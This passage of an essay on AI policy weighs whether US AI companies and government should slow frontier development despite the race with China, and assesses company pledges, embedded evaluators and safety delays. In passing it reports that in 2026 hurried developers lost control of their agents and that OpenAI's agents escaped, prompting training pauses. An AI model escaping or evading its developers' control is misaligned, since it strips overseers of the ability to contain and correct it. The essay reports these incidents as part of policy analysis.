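| Others will build it regardless | Rivals would slow a lot if the leader did | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met |
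| They are close enough to matter | They are far behind, or racing can't shake them off | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| Their hands are worse | A leader in a hurry is about as dangerous | Partly met | Partly met | Unmet |
| Being ahead prevents the harm | The harm comes anyway | Partly met | Partly met | Mostly met |
| Nothing less dangerous would do | A law or agreement would work | Unmet, but barely tried | Partly met | Unmet |

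None of the conditions is fully met for China. Its developers would slow down without American models to learn from, but not stop. Faster American progress has kept them a few months behind, but no further. A hurried American company may be about as likely as a Chinese one to lose control of its AI, yet the fear of an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage remains. An American lead protects against such an advantage better than against repression inside China.

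Every premise about China survives at least in part, but small failures in several premises can together defeat the argument. In the earlier invented case, the risk of disaster was 20% with racing and 25% with slowing. Racing cut the rival's chance of coming first from 50% to 20%. If it now cuts that chance only to 35%, because the rival learns from the leader, the risk from racing rises to about 24%, and racing is still safer than slowing. The risk is also 24% if the cut is as large as before but the leader's own chance of disaster in a hurry is 20%, not 15%. If both changes are true, the risk from racing is 27% and slowing is safer, even though the rival is still twice as dangerous as the leader and still quite likely to get there first.

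The evidence since 2023 points toward both changes. Distillation shows that rivals learn from leaders, and the incidents of 2026 show that leaders in a hurry can lose control of their agents. Nobody can measure the real values, so this evidence doesn't prove that racing is now the worse choice. But holders of the argument can't defend full speed just by showing that China is close behind and would be worse hands, which is all that most public versions of the argument try to show.

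The conditions support a duty to slow down much more strongly than a duty to stop. A unilateral American halt of several years would let Chinese developers pass the leaders, and people who hold the race rationale have no reason to accept that as long as those developers are the worse hands. A slowdown shorter than the American lead would not let them pass. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is far more dangerous than Amodei does, agrees with him that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

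### One company or all of them

A company can accept all this and still say that the duty to slow down falls on the industry as a whole. Commenting on Amodei's essay, the education researcher Stephen Downes noted a report in which Anthropic said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the missing wider deliberation. Anthropic is largely right about timing, since a single company leads its American competitors by perhaps a month and its pause alone would do little to delay when the world gets a given capability.

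A company that slows down alone can still reduce the risk of accidents. Suppose that four companies each have an independent 4% chance of causing a disaster through haste, which makes the chance of at least one disaster about 15%. If one company halves its own risk by slowing down, the total falls to about 13%. If all four do, it falls to about 8%. A joint slowdown helps far more, but the lone company has still reduced a risk that only it could reduce.

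A company that slows down alone might lose its lead to a less careful competitor. How much this matters depends on what the company needs the lead for. Amodei concedes that a company can still set an example from second place, though less powerfully. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this against Anthropic, which he describes as racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top as well. Its example encourages competitors to join both races. If a company in second place would keep most of its influence on safety, the need for influence can't justify much of the danger of coming first.

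A single company probably has a duty to take precautions that delay it by days or weeks, but not to stop competing. It also has a duty to make a joint slowdown possible. A company that says only a joint pause would work and then does nothing to bring one about is using its competitors as an excuse. A company can help bring one about without falling behind, by publicly promising to slow down if named competitors do the same, accepting verification, and supporting a law that would bind it.

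By September 2026, American companies had less reason to assume that their competitors would refuse to slow down. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Altman answered Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same employee-like access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is a greater risk than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

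If all three meant it, each of their companies would rather slow down together than race, but they lack a way to trust one another, which a government can supply. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Trump instead complained of "very negative forces" raising exaggerated concerns. The White House accord he signed with the companies later that month covers monitoring and audits, but not the speed of development. The duty to slow down therefore falls most heavily on the US government, because it can bind every American company at once, controls the chips, and has a lead of months to draw on, while a company has only weeks.

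One employee's resignation hardly slows a company, just as Rotblat's did not slow work on the bomb. But the race rationale gives an employee little reason to stay silent, since a warning doesn't help China to train a model. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit a few days before Amodei's essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Vitalik calls leaving and warning the public "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness".

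### What they have done since September

Anthropic has kept its main unilateral promise by starting to work with embedded evaluators. In November it went further, adopting a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and postponing the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14-day waits throughout the rapid phase of progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of most office work about four weeks later.

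The training delay sounds larger but may achieve less. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. On that estimate, the delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but it has hardly slowed the race. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz concludes that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

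OpenAI's delays have been longer, but less of that time was given up voluntarily. It postponed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen the safeguards, and later that month it cancelled a release over safety concerns. It has also paused training more than once. Several of these delays followed its agents' escapes, so they show that OpenAI will stop after something has gone badly wrong, whereas pacing means stopping before that happens. Musk's agreement on social media doesn't commit him to anything, and xAI had the lowest safety grade of any American company in the summer index.

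The media scholar Dave Karpf thinks commercial interests will determine what the companies do. He believes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is probably sincere, but that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them when they get in its way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Ingham (2026), in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, reports that OpenAI, whatever its reason, had postponed its own stock market listing to 2027.

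Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Bank supervisors are backed by a government and the threat of large fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside junior staff who earn about $400,000. If Anthropic's backers paid evaluators that much, they would hardly be independent, and if nobody did, many would end up applying for jobs at Anthropic.

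This criticism is strong against voluntary evaluators but weaker against what Amodei asked for in November. A law that made evaluators compulsory and let the government block a training run would provide the enforcement that Karpf says is missing. Amodei also opposes using federal law to override stricter state laws or to shield companies from lawsuits, positions that could cost Anthropic a lot. A speed limit would help whichever company is ahead when it begins, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong, and two of Anthropic's main competitors endorsed the idea of pacing while they were behind.

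Companies' actions since September have only partly matched their words. The delays so far have lasted days or weeks, compared with an American lead of perhaps seven months, and no company has published the conditions under which it would slow down further. Anthropic could publish such conditions without waiting for a law. It could name the test results, the incidents or the share of research done by AI that would make it stop using a new model to build the next one, and let its embedded evaluators say when those conditions had been met.
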